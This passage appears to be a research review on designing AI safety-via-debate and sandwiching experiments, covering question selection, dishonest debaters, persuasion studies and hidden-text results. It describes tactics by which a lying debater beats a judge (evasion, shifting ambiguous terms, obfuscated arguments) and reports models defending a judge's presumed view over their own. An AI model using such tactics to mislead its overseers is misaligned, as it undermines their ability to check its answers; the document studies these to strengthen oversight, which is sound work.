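Irving and Askell also suggest, as an optional feature, that some tasks involve known biases. A study that asks only neutral questions may conclude that judges are reliable even if they would fail on questions involving race or gender. Ideally, tasks would also be realistic, because people can easily mistake success on puzzles for evidence about science or ethics.

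A study can also make debate look worse than it is by using debaters who know no more than the judge. Asking the judge directly is then enough, so debate appears to add nothing. According to Carro and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the debaters could classify answers better than the judge could.

The judge also has to be able to check something, either by recognizing a fact as true or by looking it up. Suppose two debaters see a coin land and the judge does not. One says heads, the other says tails, and judges are right half the time. No judge could have done better, so this result doesn't show that people can't tell truth from lies.

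The experimenter has to know the true answers independently of the debate. If the answer key is wrong for one question in ten, a perfect judge scores 90%. If those errors are unrelated to the verdicts, they also shrink every difference between conditions by a fifth. A true gain of ten points then looks like eight, and detecting it takes about 56% more verdicts. In practice the errors are worse than random noise, because the debater labelled honest is defending a falsehood, and if the judge notices this, the correct verdict is counted as a failure of debate.

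Finally, there must be enough questions, judges and debaters. With too few, the study may report a chance result in either direction.

### Which criteria conflict

Questions with known answers are less likely to have plausible false ones. The easiest answers to establish are often the ones everybody knows, and questions that leave judges uncertain may also divide experts. Tests of ethical bias have a similar problem, because people disagree most about the subjects where bias matters most.

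Data is hard to collect when debaters must know much more than the judge. Few people know enough quantum physics to debate it, for example, and fewer still can also lie about it convincingly. Having the judge only read a transcript removes tells, such as which debater hesitates when questioned, but it also stops the judge from asking what a word means.

Realism conflicts with most of the other criteria. Irving and Askell therefore suggest starting with artificial tasks and moving towards realistic ones, using different experiments to cover different criteria. They acknowledge that this takes longer and could miss problems that appear only when several difficulties occur together.

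### Debating a picture the judge cannot see

In 2018, AI systems were worse than people at most tasks, so researchers could not easily study how to supervise a more capable system. Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, so that their advantage is in knowledge instead of ability. They built a website for a game that does this with photographs.

Both debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog. One argues for the true answer and the other has to lie. They can say anything and draw rectangles on the picture, but the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background instead of the picture. Each debater may also reveal one pixel during the whole debate, and that pixel is the only contribution that cannot be false.

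Suppose the honest debater says the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The dishonest debater, who claims the picture shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Each lie has to fit the surrounding parts of the picture, so the dispute moves to smaller and smaller regions. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals.

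Each debater can reveal only one pixel but can also state the colours of other pixels without revealing them. If a statement is false, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so an opponent who doesn't reveal it has in effect accepted the statement.

In informal games the honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell point out that a judge can ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest debater can read details off the picture, while the dishonest one has to quickly invent consistent ones. The judge will probably pick the right side, but will have tested how fluently a person can lie. The experiment would look like a success because the trick favours honesty. This made Irving and Askell wary of running a full version without more careful design.

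Irving and colleagues also suggested a variant in which the debaters see a Wikipedia page and may reveal one word of it. This would still provide many questions, and their subject matter would be closer to that of real questions.

### Experts arguing before a layperson

For a more realistic task, two experts can debate a question from their field before a judge who doesn't know the subject. The answer that the debaters or the field agree on counts as correct. Irving and Askell consider this approximate truth good enough for an informative experiment. They suggest that people with non-academic expertise, such as knowledge of a sport, a hobby or local customs, could also serve as debaters at lower cost.

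Researchers at OpenAI tried a few such debates informally. One was about whether two classes of computational problems, PP and BPP, are probably equal. The debaters could point to a short piece of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question. To limit tells, they wrote nearly the whole debate with little input from a layperson and then showed the transcript to other laypeople. Even the layperson who had been present believed the liar, having misunderstood the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the misunderstanding, but did not know what the judge was thinking.

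The judge has to understand the question before the debate can test anything else. An experimenter who saw only the verdicts might have concluded instead that laypeople cannot judge mathematics.

In the next debate, the judge could comment and ask questions throughout. The debate was about how fast a quantum computer can solve boolean satisfiability, the task of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". No one has proved the answer. The honest debater said the time needed probably grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The dishonest debater, who privately agreed, claimed that with a known algorithm the time grows only as roughly the square of that number.

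The rules capped the debate at 3,000 words. Each debater could truthfully cite one sentence from Wikipedia, excluding pages about this problem, and could lie about everything else. They could not take back moves, because an earlier debate that allowed this had taken many hours. People who judged the finished transcript recorded how confident they were before reading it, and were asked to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes judging.

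After several digressions, the debate focused on one step of the dishonest debater's algorithm. In quantum mechanics, each state has an amplitude, and squaring its size gives the state's probability. The step moved a small amount from one amplitude to another. The honest debater used the one citation to support the law that the probabilities of all outcomes always add up to one, then calculated that they would not after this step. The dishonest debater answered that a measurement would restore the total. The honest debater replied that the law must also hold before the measurement, and the debate then reached its limit.

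All the judges identified the honest debater. The example shows how a single checkable sentence can be enough to support an argument that the judge could not have constructed. Irving and Askell do not offer the result as data, and it would be weak data because it concerns one question and the transcript still contained a judge's live questions.

The OpenAI team continued this work in the second half of 2019. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe it as a search for ways to get correct and helpful answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts. The team used physics puzzles that confuse most people but have clear answers, which avoids much of the doubt about the answer key.

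### Hidden texts and little-known facts

Hidden-text experiments keep the main advantage of the picture game, the experimenter's exact control over what the judge sees. Many use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Any educated reader with enough time can answer the questions, so the answer key does not depend on experts, and verified quotations give the judge something to check. But the judges would have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it, so the experiments test whether a judge can work with fragments more than whether a judge can follow difficult arguments.

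Carro and colleagues built their questions about little-known technologies around prior beliefs. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general belief and pairs of specific claims that fit those beliefs. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is more likely to believe that US policy in the 1970s supported exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. The false claims are therefore plausible, and the experimenter can explain why. About half the judges start with each general belief.

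The debaters had to argue in line with the general belief behind their claim. Carro and colleagues feared that without this rule, language models trained to be truthful might drift towards the same position and just word it differently. If both sides said nearly the same thing, the experiment would make judges look worse than they are.

These debates have no hidden text that the judge can ask the debaters to quote. Unless the experimenter allows some outside source, the judge can check only the facts they happen to recognize. The questions also take a lot of work to write, and news coverage can make an obscure topic familiar.

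### Borrowing tasks from research on bias

Psychologists and economists have already measured many human errors, and Irving and Askell suggest turning some of the tasks from those studies into debates. In one well-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly gave them names that sounded White or African American, and found that the name alone changed the chance of a reply.

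In a debate version, the judge would hear arguments on both sides and then decide whether to call the applicant back. An argument that relied on the name might sound so plainly racist that it discouraged some judges from discriminating. Nobody knows which applicants deserve a call, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter, so the experimenter can compare verdicts on identical résumés with different names.

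This measures consistency, which is only part of accuracy. A judge who rejects every applicant would show no bias by this measure but would be useless. The original employers also didn't know they were in an experiment. People judging a debate would know, and may behave better than usual as a result.

Choices between gambles offer a nearly unlimited supply of questions because a program can generate new examples. A judge might choose between $2 for certain and a gamble that pays $1 with a 40% chance and $3 otherwise. Erev and colleagues described gambles by 11 numerical properties, which were enough to reproduce 14 known biases.

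The argument here may be too short. An honest debater can show in one line that the gamble above is worth $2.20 on average, which leaves a dishonest debater little room to reply. The right answer is also somewhat uncertain, because a person who dislikes risk may reasonably take the $2. An experimenter could remove that uncertainty by asking which option pays more on average, but this would be an arithmetic question and would no longer test the judge's preferences.

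### Sandwiching a model between novices and experts

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a more general design called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which an AI model is more capable than the participants but less reliable than experts. The participants try to get the model to do the task well without help from experts or anything experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, to mark the result.

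Medical advice is one example. A language model has learned from a great deal of medical research, but also from outdated studies and social media posts. People with no medical training, working without a doctor's help, would try to make the model give only sound advice. Doctors would then check whether they had succeeded. The participants would be in the same position as anyone using a system more capable than any expert, except that doctors could tell them when they were wrong.

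*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first, simplified version of this design. Bowman and colleagues note that debate suits the design because a debater with a false answer has to mislead the judge, even if the underlying model is normally helpful. Their participants only chatted with an AI assistant, which they could not retrain, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

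The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories. The QuALITY questions had a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the story. On MMLU, participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the best automatic method scored 66%. On QuALITY, participants scored 49% alone and 77% with the assistant, while the best automatic method scored 67%. Published estimates of expert scores were 90% on MMLU and 93.5% on QuALITY.

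This was encouraging at the time, but people could have got the same result on the exam questions without catching any of the assistant's errors. Each question had four options, so people who knew nothing would have scored 25% by guessing. A score of 57% is what people would get if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they had instead copied the assistant on the questions they didn't know, they would have scored about 76%, which matches the actual result. This assumes the assistant did as well on those questions as it did overall (57%). For the stories, the same calculation gives 72%, a few points below the actual score, so checking the assistant against the text may have helped there.

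Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suspected the same strategy. Participants who spent more than one turn talking to the assistant about an exam question were less likely to answer it correctly. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern doesn't suggest that cross-examination explained the gain.

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions they expected participants to know little about, from contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants saw four two-option questions, which the researchers selected so that the model's direct answer was right on three of the four. Participants were 55% accurate before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, which was worse than the model's own 75%. The two studies differ in other ways, so the questions may not explain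 the whole reversal. Still, to show that people can supervise a model, researchers need to rule out that people merely added their own knowledge to the model's. Recchia and colleagues expect that contribution to shrink as models learn more.

Researchers still use this design for tasks without multiple-choice answers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model that writes software requirements, and an expert evaluator judges how well the final document matches what the user wanted.

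### How the tasks compare

The ratings below assume that people play the debaters, and they are rough, because much depends on the individual question.

| Criterion | Hidden picture | Expert debate | Hidden text | Little-known facts | Résumés | Gambles | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Yes | Roughly | Mostly | Yes | In part | In part | Yes |
| Plausible false answer | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
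| Debaters know more | Yes | Yes | Yes | If prepared | No | Barely | If experts |
| Argument exceeds debate | Yes | Usually | Usually | Varies | Varies | Rarely | Varies |
| Checkable facts | One pixel each | A few | Quotations | Few | Yes | Yes | Few |
| No giveaways | No | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Enough data | Yes | No | Yes | Laborious | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known biases | No | Possible | Rarely | Prior beliefs | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
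| Realistic | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |

Every column has a weakness. Hidden texts are probably the safest choice for a first experiment, since their main shortcoming is a lack of realism, which the experimenter knows about in advance. Once the procedure works, expert questions are the natural next step for testing whether it still works with unfamiliar concepts.

### Ways to create a knowledge gap

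Hiding information from the judge creates the cleanest gap between what the judge and the debaters know, because the experimenter can widen or narrow it by changing how much the judge sees. However, this method leaves out differences in understanding. Irving and colleagues also stress that any information the debaters reveal must be genuine. Otherwise the judge can only guess, as with an unseen coin toss.

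A time limit works similarly. Bowman and colleagues' participants could have read the stories in 15 to 30 minutes but had only five. This lets researchers study how people cope with too much material, but it also adds stress. A judge who is short of time also differs from one who would never understand the material.

Using experts as debaters brings in concepts the judge doesn't know, as real supervision often will. The experimenter gives up some control, because judges differ in what they already know and nobody can measure exactly how much less they know than the experts. Experts may also have no practice at arguing for something false.

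Another option is to give the debaters tools that the judge lacks, such as a calculator or the ability to run code. This lets the debaters compute things the judge can't, but it doesn't make them better than the judge at reasoning or persuading. The gap is also artificial if judges in real use would have the same tools.

Carro and colleagues instead used a debater model more capable than its judges. They argue that this captures a broad difference in ability, including persuasion, while the other methods isolate one factor. Their evidence for the gap comes from general leaderboards, which they admit are a limited measure. A model can rank first on every leaderboard and still be wrong about a particular question. A stronger model also makes it harder to find experts who can supply the answer key, and beyond some point nobody yet knows the answers to the questions.

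An experiment could combine these methods by having experts debate a technical document that the judge sees only in quotations. The debate would then involve concepts unfamiliar to the judge and facts that the judge can verify.

### Screening a set of questions

The experimenter can screen questions in roughly this order, with the cheap checks first:

1. Have at least two people with full information answer every question without seeing the key. Discard any question on which they disagree with the key or each other, and any that a reader could take in two ways.
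2. Ask someone who knows the answer to write the whole case for it within the debate's word limit. If a layperson can verify that case line by line, the question is too easy to settle.
3. List the facts the judge will be able to check. If the list is empty, drop the question.
4. Give the questions to people similar to the future judges, with the answer options but no debate, and record their choices and confidence.
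5. Ask the debaters the same questions directly, and keep only sets on which they clearly do better than the judges.
6. Hold a few trial debates and see whether people can spot the liar from timing or style alone. Then fix the final set, leaving out the questions used for practice.

Published questions need checking too. Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to give MMLU questions to human participants, and they found recurring formatting errors in the questions during their pilots.

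Researchers should test AI debaters on each question several times before the experiment, because one test may not show which answer a model will support. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the model had been wrong when tested beforehand. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the experiment.

The direct-answering pretest in the fourth step needs the most care. An average near 50% on two-option questions does not prove that judges are guessing, because they may know half the answers and hold firm false beliefs about the rest, so the experimenter has to look at each question separately. Questions that most people confidently get wrong are worth keeping as a separate group because they test whether debate can correct a false belief.

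Suppose 20 people answer each question and the experimenter keeps those that between 6 and 14 people get right. This keeps 96% of the questions on which everyone is guessing. A question that 85% of people can answer has only a 7% chance of being kept, but one that 70% can answer has a better than even chance. Twenty answers are enough to remove the obviously easy questions, but the final experiment still needs its own direct-answering condition.

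Reusing the pretest as the no-debate condition can make a useless debate appear to help. Suppose all 20 people in the pretest guess on every question, and the experimenter tries to select difficult ones by keeping only those that at most 8 of them got right. About a quarter of the questions qualify, with an average pretest score of 36%. New judges who also guess after the debate will average 50%, so the debate appears to add 14 percentage points.

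Some judges will know too much even when the questions suit everyone else. Bowman and colleagues excluded two of their ten participants, one in each group, who had scored 84% and 89% unaided, while the others in their groups averaged 57% and 49%. They had reason to, because these two already had the knowledge that the model was supposed to supply. But Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion made it harder to see cases where the model's help was no use. Experimenters can reduce this problem by setting a cut-off score and testing judges on separate questions before anyone has seen how they do with a debate.

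## Finding or training debaters who can argue for a false answer

Even with well-chosen questions, an experiment can overrate debate if the debaters defending false answers do it badly. This is likely to be a serious problem when the debaters are experts. A biologist may have spent twenty years defending claims she believed without ever trying to get a false one past a colleague. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell warn that experts may only have practice at telling the truth, with the possible exception of those in law, politics and philosophy. Having debaters swap sides evens out differences in general ability but doesn't fix this, because nearly everyone is more practised at honesty. If the honest side wins 75% of debates, part of its lead may come from truth being easier to defend and part from the debaters' inexperience at lying, and the win rate alone can't separate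 the two.

A study therefore needs evidence that its dishonest debaters argued well if it reports that debate succeeded, or that its honest debaters did if it reports that debate failed.

### People in place of machines

Human-only debate is based on a technique in human-computer interaction called "Wizard of Oz". To study how people would use a machine that doesn't exist yet, researchers have a hidden person simulate it while participants believe they are using a computer. But in Irving and Askell's version, the judge knows that the debaters are people. Social scientists can run these debates without a background in machine learning, and the results can inform later experiments with AI debaters.

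Irving and Askell cite the Factored Cognition project at the research organisation Ought as a precedent. Teams of people split hard questions into easier ones and combined the answers. This imitated iterated amplification, a proposed training method in which people break questions down and a model learns to give answers consistent with the breakdown. Debate experiments likewise have people act out a training method before machines can carry it out. But debate also requires someone to defend a false answer as well as it can be defended, whereas splitting up a question only requires people to cooperate.

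### How OpenAI's dishonest debaters won

The OpenAI team that ran human-only debates in 2019 took most of its questions from the puzzle book *Thinking Physics*. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the debaters argue whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts.

While preparing arguments for a false answer, the researchers sometimes found that the question was underspecified and the "false" answer was quite reasonable. They also had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why.

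Barnes and colleagues first planned to collect many verdicts from online workers on debates made up of statements of up to 350 characters. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. They then recruited better judges and let them talk to the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on one. From then on, the researchers mostly tested debates among themselves, with some contractors as debaters. They aimed for more than 90% correct verdicts after at most ten minutes of reading, which was quicker to check than a statistical comparison with a baseline.

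Several dishonest tactics worked, and the simplest was evasion. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections each side had answered.

Dishonest debaters also won by choosing how to break the problem down. A debater who splits a problem up the wrong way can make a series of true statements that lead to a false answer. If the honest debater spends the whole debate attacking that argument, the judge never sees a better way to approach the problem.

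The researchers responded with rules that treat both sides alike. Both debaters write at the same time, and each must build a case and can attack the other's. To stop evasion, the rules also narrow the dispute each round. Each debater supports their position with two to four short claims, and the opponent objects to some of them. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the topic of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. To be conservative, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

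Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity more useful to dishonest debaters. Suppose one claims that the iceberg in a tub displaces more water once its air has escaped, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, which does displace more water, or the ice together with the air, whose total displacement stays the same. The debater can say they meant only the ice if the opponent disputes that displacement rises, and the ice and the air if the opponent disputes that the tub overflows. No single meaning supports both steps, but this is hard to show a judge in 250 characters.

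The team addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from when it wrote the disputed claim, before it knew which step would be attacked. If the copy answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the tub overflows. If it answers that the term means the ice and the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge. In the mathematical model of debate, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

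An experimenter can copy an AI debater by restoring the conversation to an earlier point, but can only approximate this with people. In one version, two people agree in good faith to go back and replay the debate if one of them has changed their meaning. In another, each side has two people, one of whom leaves the room before the debate and later answers from the other's notes. The researchers had not tested the second version.

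The next tactic was to hide the flaw in an argument too large for either debater to check. This is called an obfuscated argument, and the researchers had no fix for it.

These trials were informal, and the people who invented the lies often also designed the rules. The trials are useful mainly as a method. The team ran debates, and whenever a lie won, they described exactly why and changed the rules. If a set of rules seemed to hold up, the team planned to try harder to break it, a step needed to make a good result believable. They would do this with more debates, harder questions, people assigned to find failures, and a cash bounty.

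### Getting a truthful model to defend a falsehood

AI debaters cost less than experts and don't get tired, but developers train most of them to be truthful. A model assigned a false answer may concede halfway through the debate. It may also switch to a vague position that both sides could accept, which leaves the judge with nothing to decide.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that it may not concede and must defend its position to the end. This can keep the model from conceding but can't make it look hard for a convincing lie. Carro and colleagues went further in their 2026 experiment by tying each debater's argument to a general belief about the topic.

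That rule is meant to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous language, which is one of the ways OpenAI's human debaters beat good judges. It makes the debates easier to interpret, but it also takes away a tactic that the dishonest side would have in real training. An experimenter who uses such a rule could also run a smaller set of debates without it. Readers who don't know the debaters' assignments could then write down what each speech claims, which would show whether the model was blurring its position to avoid lying or to win.

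Another remedy is to train the model to win debates. This changes both what the model will say and how well it argues, but it also creates new problems.

### Do models argue better for what they believe?

A debater arguing for a false answer isn't lying if it believes the answer. A model may defend an error sincerely and well, and the experimenter will count the debate as a test of lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what difference belief makes in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*.

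The researchers put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and they treated its most common answer as its belief. They discarded any question on which rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

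The researchers rated the debaters with Elo, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

The judge's own opinions could explain much of the result, though. When both sides wrote at the same time, the judge gave 24 verdicts per question, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side, whichever models were arguing. One question asks whether a judge in a criminal case should take a bribe to let a defendant go. Presumably all the models, including the LLM judge, believe the answer is no. A debater arguing against its own belief is then also arguing against the judge's, which is harder. A cleaner test would use questions on which two models disagree, so that each position has one debater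 who believes it and one who doesn't.

The experiment also had no human judges and no known answers, so it couldn't measure judge accuracy. But three of its other findings are useful to anyone choosing AI debaters.

When the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying, the second speaker won more often in nearly every pairing. A debater that always goes second will therefore look stronger than it is.

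When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the model's, the model often chose to defend the judge's presumed view instead of its own. Without such a description, it rarely argued against its own view. The side a model chooses therefore doesn't reliably show what it believes, so the experimenter should ask the model for its view beforehand, in a separate conversation.

Another model compared single arguments without knowing who had won. It rated arguments that went against the debater's own beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though they won fewer debates. So if a panel finds the speeches for false answers well written, that doesn't show that the dishonest debaters were strong.

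### How people compare with AI as persuaders

People who play AI debaters may be less persuasive than the systems they stand in for. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of this gap, from four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, talked to either a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about and had about eight hours of paid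 research time. All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement beyond control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
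| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the average for AI. The debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI system, read its instructions and see what it would have said in their own past conversations. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5).

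In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI system's lead seems to come from the volume of its writing. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the human debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI system to human message length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

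In debate experiments, people are therefore poor stand-ins for AI systems that write with no length limit, but they may be reasonable ones when the rules limit every speech to a paragraph, as many experiments do for the judge's sake. The table also suggests that an experimenter without access to champions can get fairly close to their performance by selecting the winners of a tournament. However, the winners were also better paid and more practised than the random workers, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

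The results don't show that AI systems would beat people in a debate before a judge. No opponent argued the other side in these conversations. The policy questions had no true answer, and participants reported their opinions rather than trying to work out who was right. An AI system that makes 37 claims gives an honest opponent 37 chances to catch a falsehood, but it may also make more claims than the opponent has room to answer. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

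Persuasion experiments show what happens without an opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share that was inaccurate and whether participants felt their partner had lied. AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, and debate judges know less by design. If debate works, it must be because the opponent exposes falsehoods that the judge would have missed.

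### Checking that dishonest debaters are strong

A simple way to test a dishonest debater is to show some judges only the case for the false answer and compare their verdicts with those of people who saw no argument. If the false case barely moves them, the dishonest debater is weak, and a later win by the honest debater will prove little. A good dishonest debater must be able to persuade an unopposed judge, but that isn't enough, because the false case also has to survive a rebuttal.

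When judges answer before and after the debate, the experimenter can count how many gave up the true answer. This count is more informative than the overall error rate, which also includes judges who were wrong from the start. In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, more than half of the judges were wrong before the debate, so many of the errors afterwards may have been existing beliefs that the honest debater failed to change.

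Experimenters can check whether dishonest debaters are still improving by plotting their win rate against the number of debates they have had. If the curve is still rising when the study ends, the final win rate underestimates how well the same people could do with more practice. Honest debaters and judges also improve with practice, so experienced dishonest debaters should have some debates against opponents as inexperienced as those they first faced, with judges who are new to the task.

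The curve has to combine results from many debaters, because detecting a rise in the dishonest win rate from 20% to 35% takes about 138 independent debates at each stage, by the same formula as for comparing two conditions. A flat curve can also mean that the debaters never found out what worked. The elite debaters had about five practice conversations before the first persuasion experiment, but no feedback on how persuasive they had been. In debate experiments, the dishonest side should see the verdict and the judge's reasons after each practice round.

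Experimenters can identify the debaters who are best at arguing for false answers by calculating each debater's win rate separately for true and false answers. Someone who wins 80% of debates when honest and 20% when dishonest has the same overall record as someone who wins half of each, but the second person is better at arguing for false answers. Each debater should face several opponents and defend both answers to the same questions.

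The debater with the highest score needs a second test on new debates, as does the most successful of several strategies. If 20 debaters each argue for a false answer in ten debates, and all of them have a 30% chance of fooling the judge each time, the top scorer will typically succeed in nearly six of the ten by luck. Even a debater who really is the best of the group may still be poor at arguing for false answers.

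Prizes give debaters a reason to look for better lies, while a flat fee per debate pays them the same for repeating the first plausible story. The bonus should depend on the verdict and be at least as large for a dishonest win as for an honest one. In the persuasion experiments, most groups earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to AI, which averaged about £8.50 for the elite debaters. The experiments didn't test what effect the bonus had, so they don't show how large a prize should be.

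The most important check is a search for new tactics. After each batch of debates, the researchers list the tactics that won debates for dishonest debaters and teach them to all the debaters, so that dishonest debaters can copy them and honest debaters can work on replies. If another 100 independent debates produce no new winning tactic, this group probably finds one in fewer than 3% of debates (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of debates). That limit applies only to these debaters. An outsider offered a bounty, or a newer model, may find a new tactic quickly, so the final search should include people who had no part in designing the rules.

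### When human debaters are still worth using

Experiments once needed human debaters because AI models couldn't hold an argument, but models now can. To estimate how often a strong AI debater will convince judges of a false answer, it makes more sense to use strong AI debaters, preferably several different models, and to check that they are arguing as well as they can.

Human debaters are still useful for developing a new set of rules, because they can change tactics within an afternoon and explain why they made a move. A contractor who agrees to lie also lacks a model's trained reluctance to do so. This makes people a good check on AI debaters. If people can win with a false answer that the models keep losing with, the models' losses don't show that the answer is indefensible.

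Experts are worth paying for when a question depends on knowledge that the models lack or get wrong. An expert could also choose the lie and have an AI system write the speeches, which would combine the expert's knowledge of where laypeople go wrong with the model's speed. If people debate against AI systems, both sides need the same word limit, and the people need enough time to use it.

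## Setting the rules of the debate: what the hidden-text experiments show

Once the questions and debaters are ready, the experimenter has to set rules for who speaks when, how much they may say, and what the judge may see and ask. The most useful evidence comes from four experiments in which people judged debates about QuALITY, the set of hard questions about long stories. The two from 2022 found no benefit from debate, but those from 2023 and 2024 did. Their rules differed in so many ways that any explanation for the different results is still partly a guess.

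### Judges who could skim the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer read a story and argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three excerpts. Each time a judge chose that answer, the writer earned 10 cents if it was true and 50 cents if it was false. The writers worked independently, so they did not rebut each other's arguments.

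The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They could scroll through the whole story, and clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the text. The workers saw some questions with the story alone, some with excerpts added, and some with both excerpts and arguments added. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, split by how the researchers had picked the false answer.

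| Why the researchers picked the false answer | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often chose it | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful readers found it the most tempting | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Both | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

The excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments lowered it again by 2 to 5.

This null result is fairly precise, unlike most from experiments with people. The released data cover 1,472 questions. With three verdicts per question, each condition has about 4,400 verdicts. That is enough to estimate a difference between conditions to within roughly two points, or perhaps three after allowing for verdicts that share a worker or a question, so a ten-point benefit from the arguments would have been obvious.

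Many workers may not have read the arguments. They took a median of 54 seconds with only the excerpts and 57 seconds when they also had up to 1,000 characters of argument to read. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Workers who ignored the arguments were about as accurate as those who read them.

The case for debate depends on rebuttal, which this experiment lacked. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added it later in 2022 in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, paying ten professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. The researchers also tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and allowed them five minutes per verdict. Judges gave one verdict after the arguments and another after the rebuttals, and could abstain. In the comparison condition, judges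 saw the story and all the excerpts but no arguments.

The final verdicts were 72% correct and 21% wrong with arguments, against 75% correct and 18% wrong without them. When the researchers rewarded abstaining more strongly, verdicts were 65% correct and 13% wrong with arguments, against 67% and 14% without. In this version, correct verdicts rose by four points after the rebuttals, but they rose by three in the comparison condition, so the extra excerpts and time probably account for most of the gain.

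Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments on accuracy. This result is less precise than the earlier one because the degrees of freedom in their analysis imply only 13 judges. If the effect varied between judges with a standard deviation of ten points, the average effect would be uncertain by about six points either way.

### Judges who never saw the story

The experiment by Michael and colleagues hid the story completely. Its 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were undergraduates from the university's debate team. A speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge wrote comments or questions and either ended the debate or continued it for a small scoring penalty. There was no time limit. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed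 3.5% of the story.

Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy (84% against 74%) has a 95% interval of roughly zero to 20 points. The p-value was 0.049 when the researchers allowed for differences between judges.

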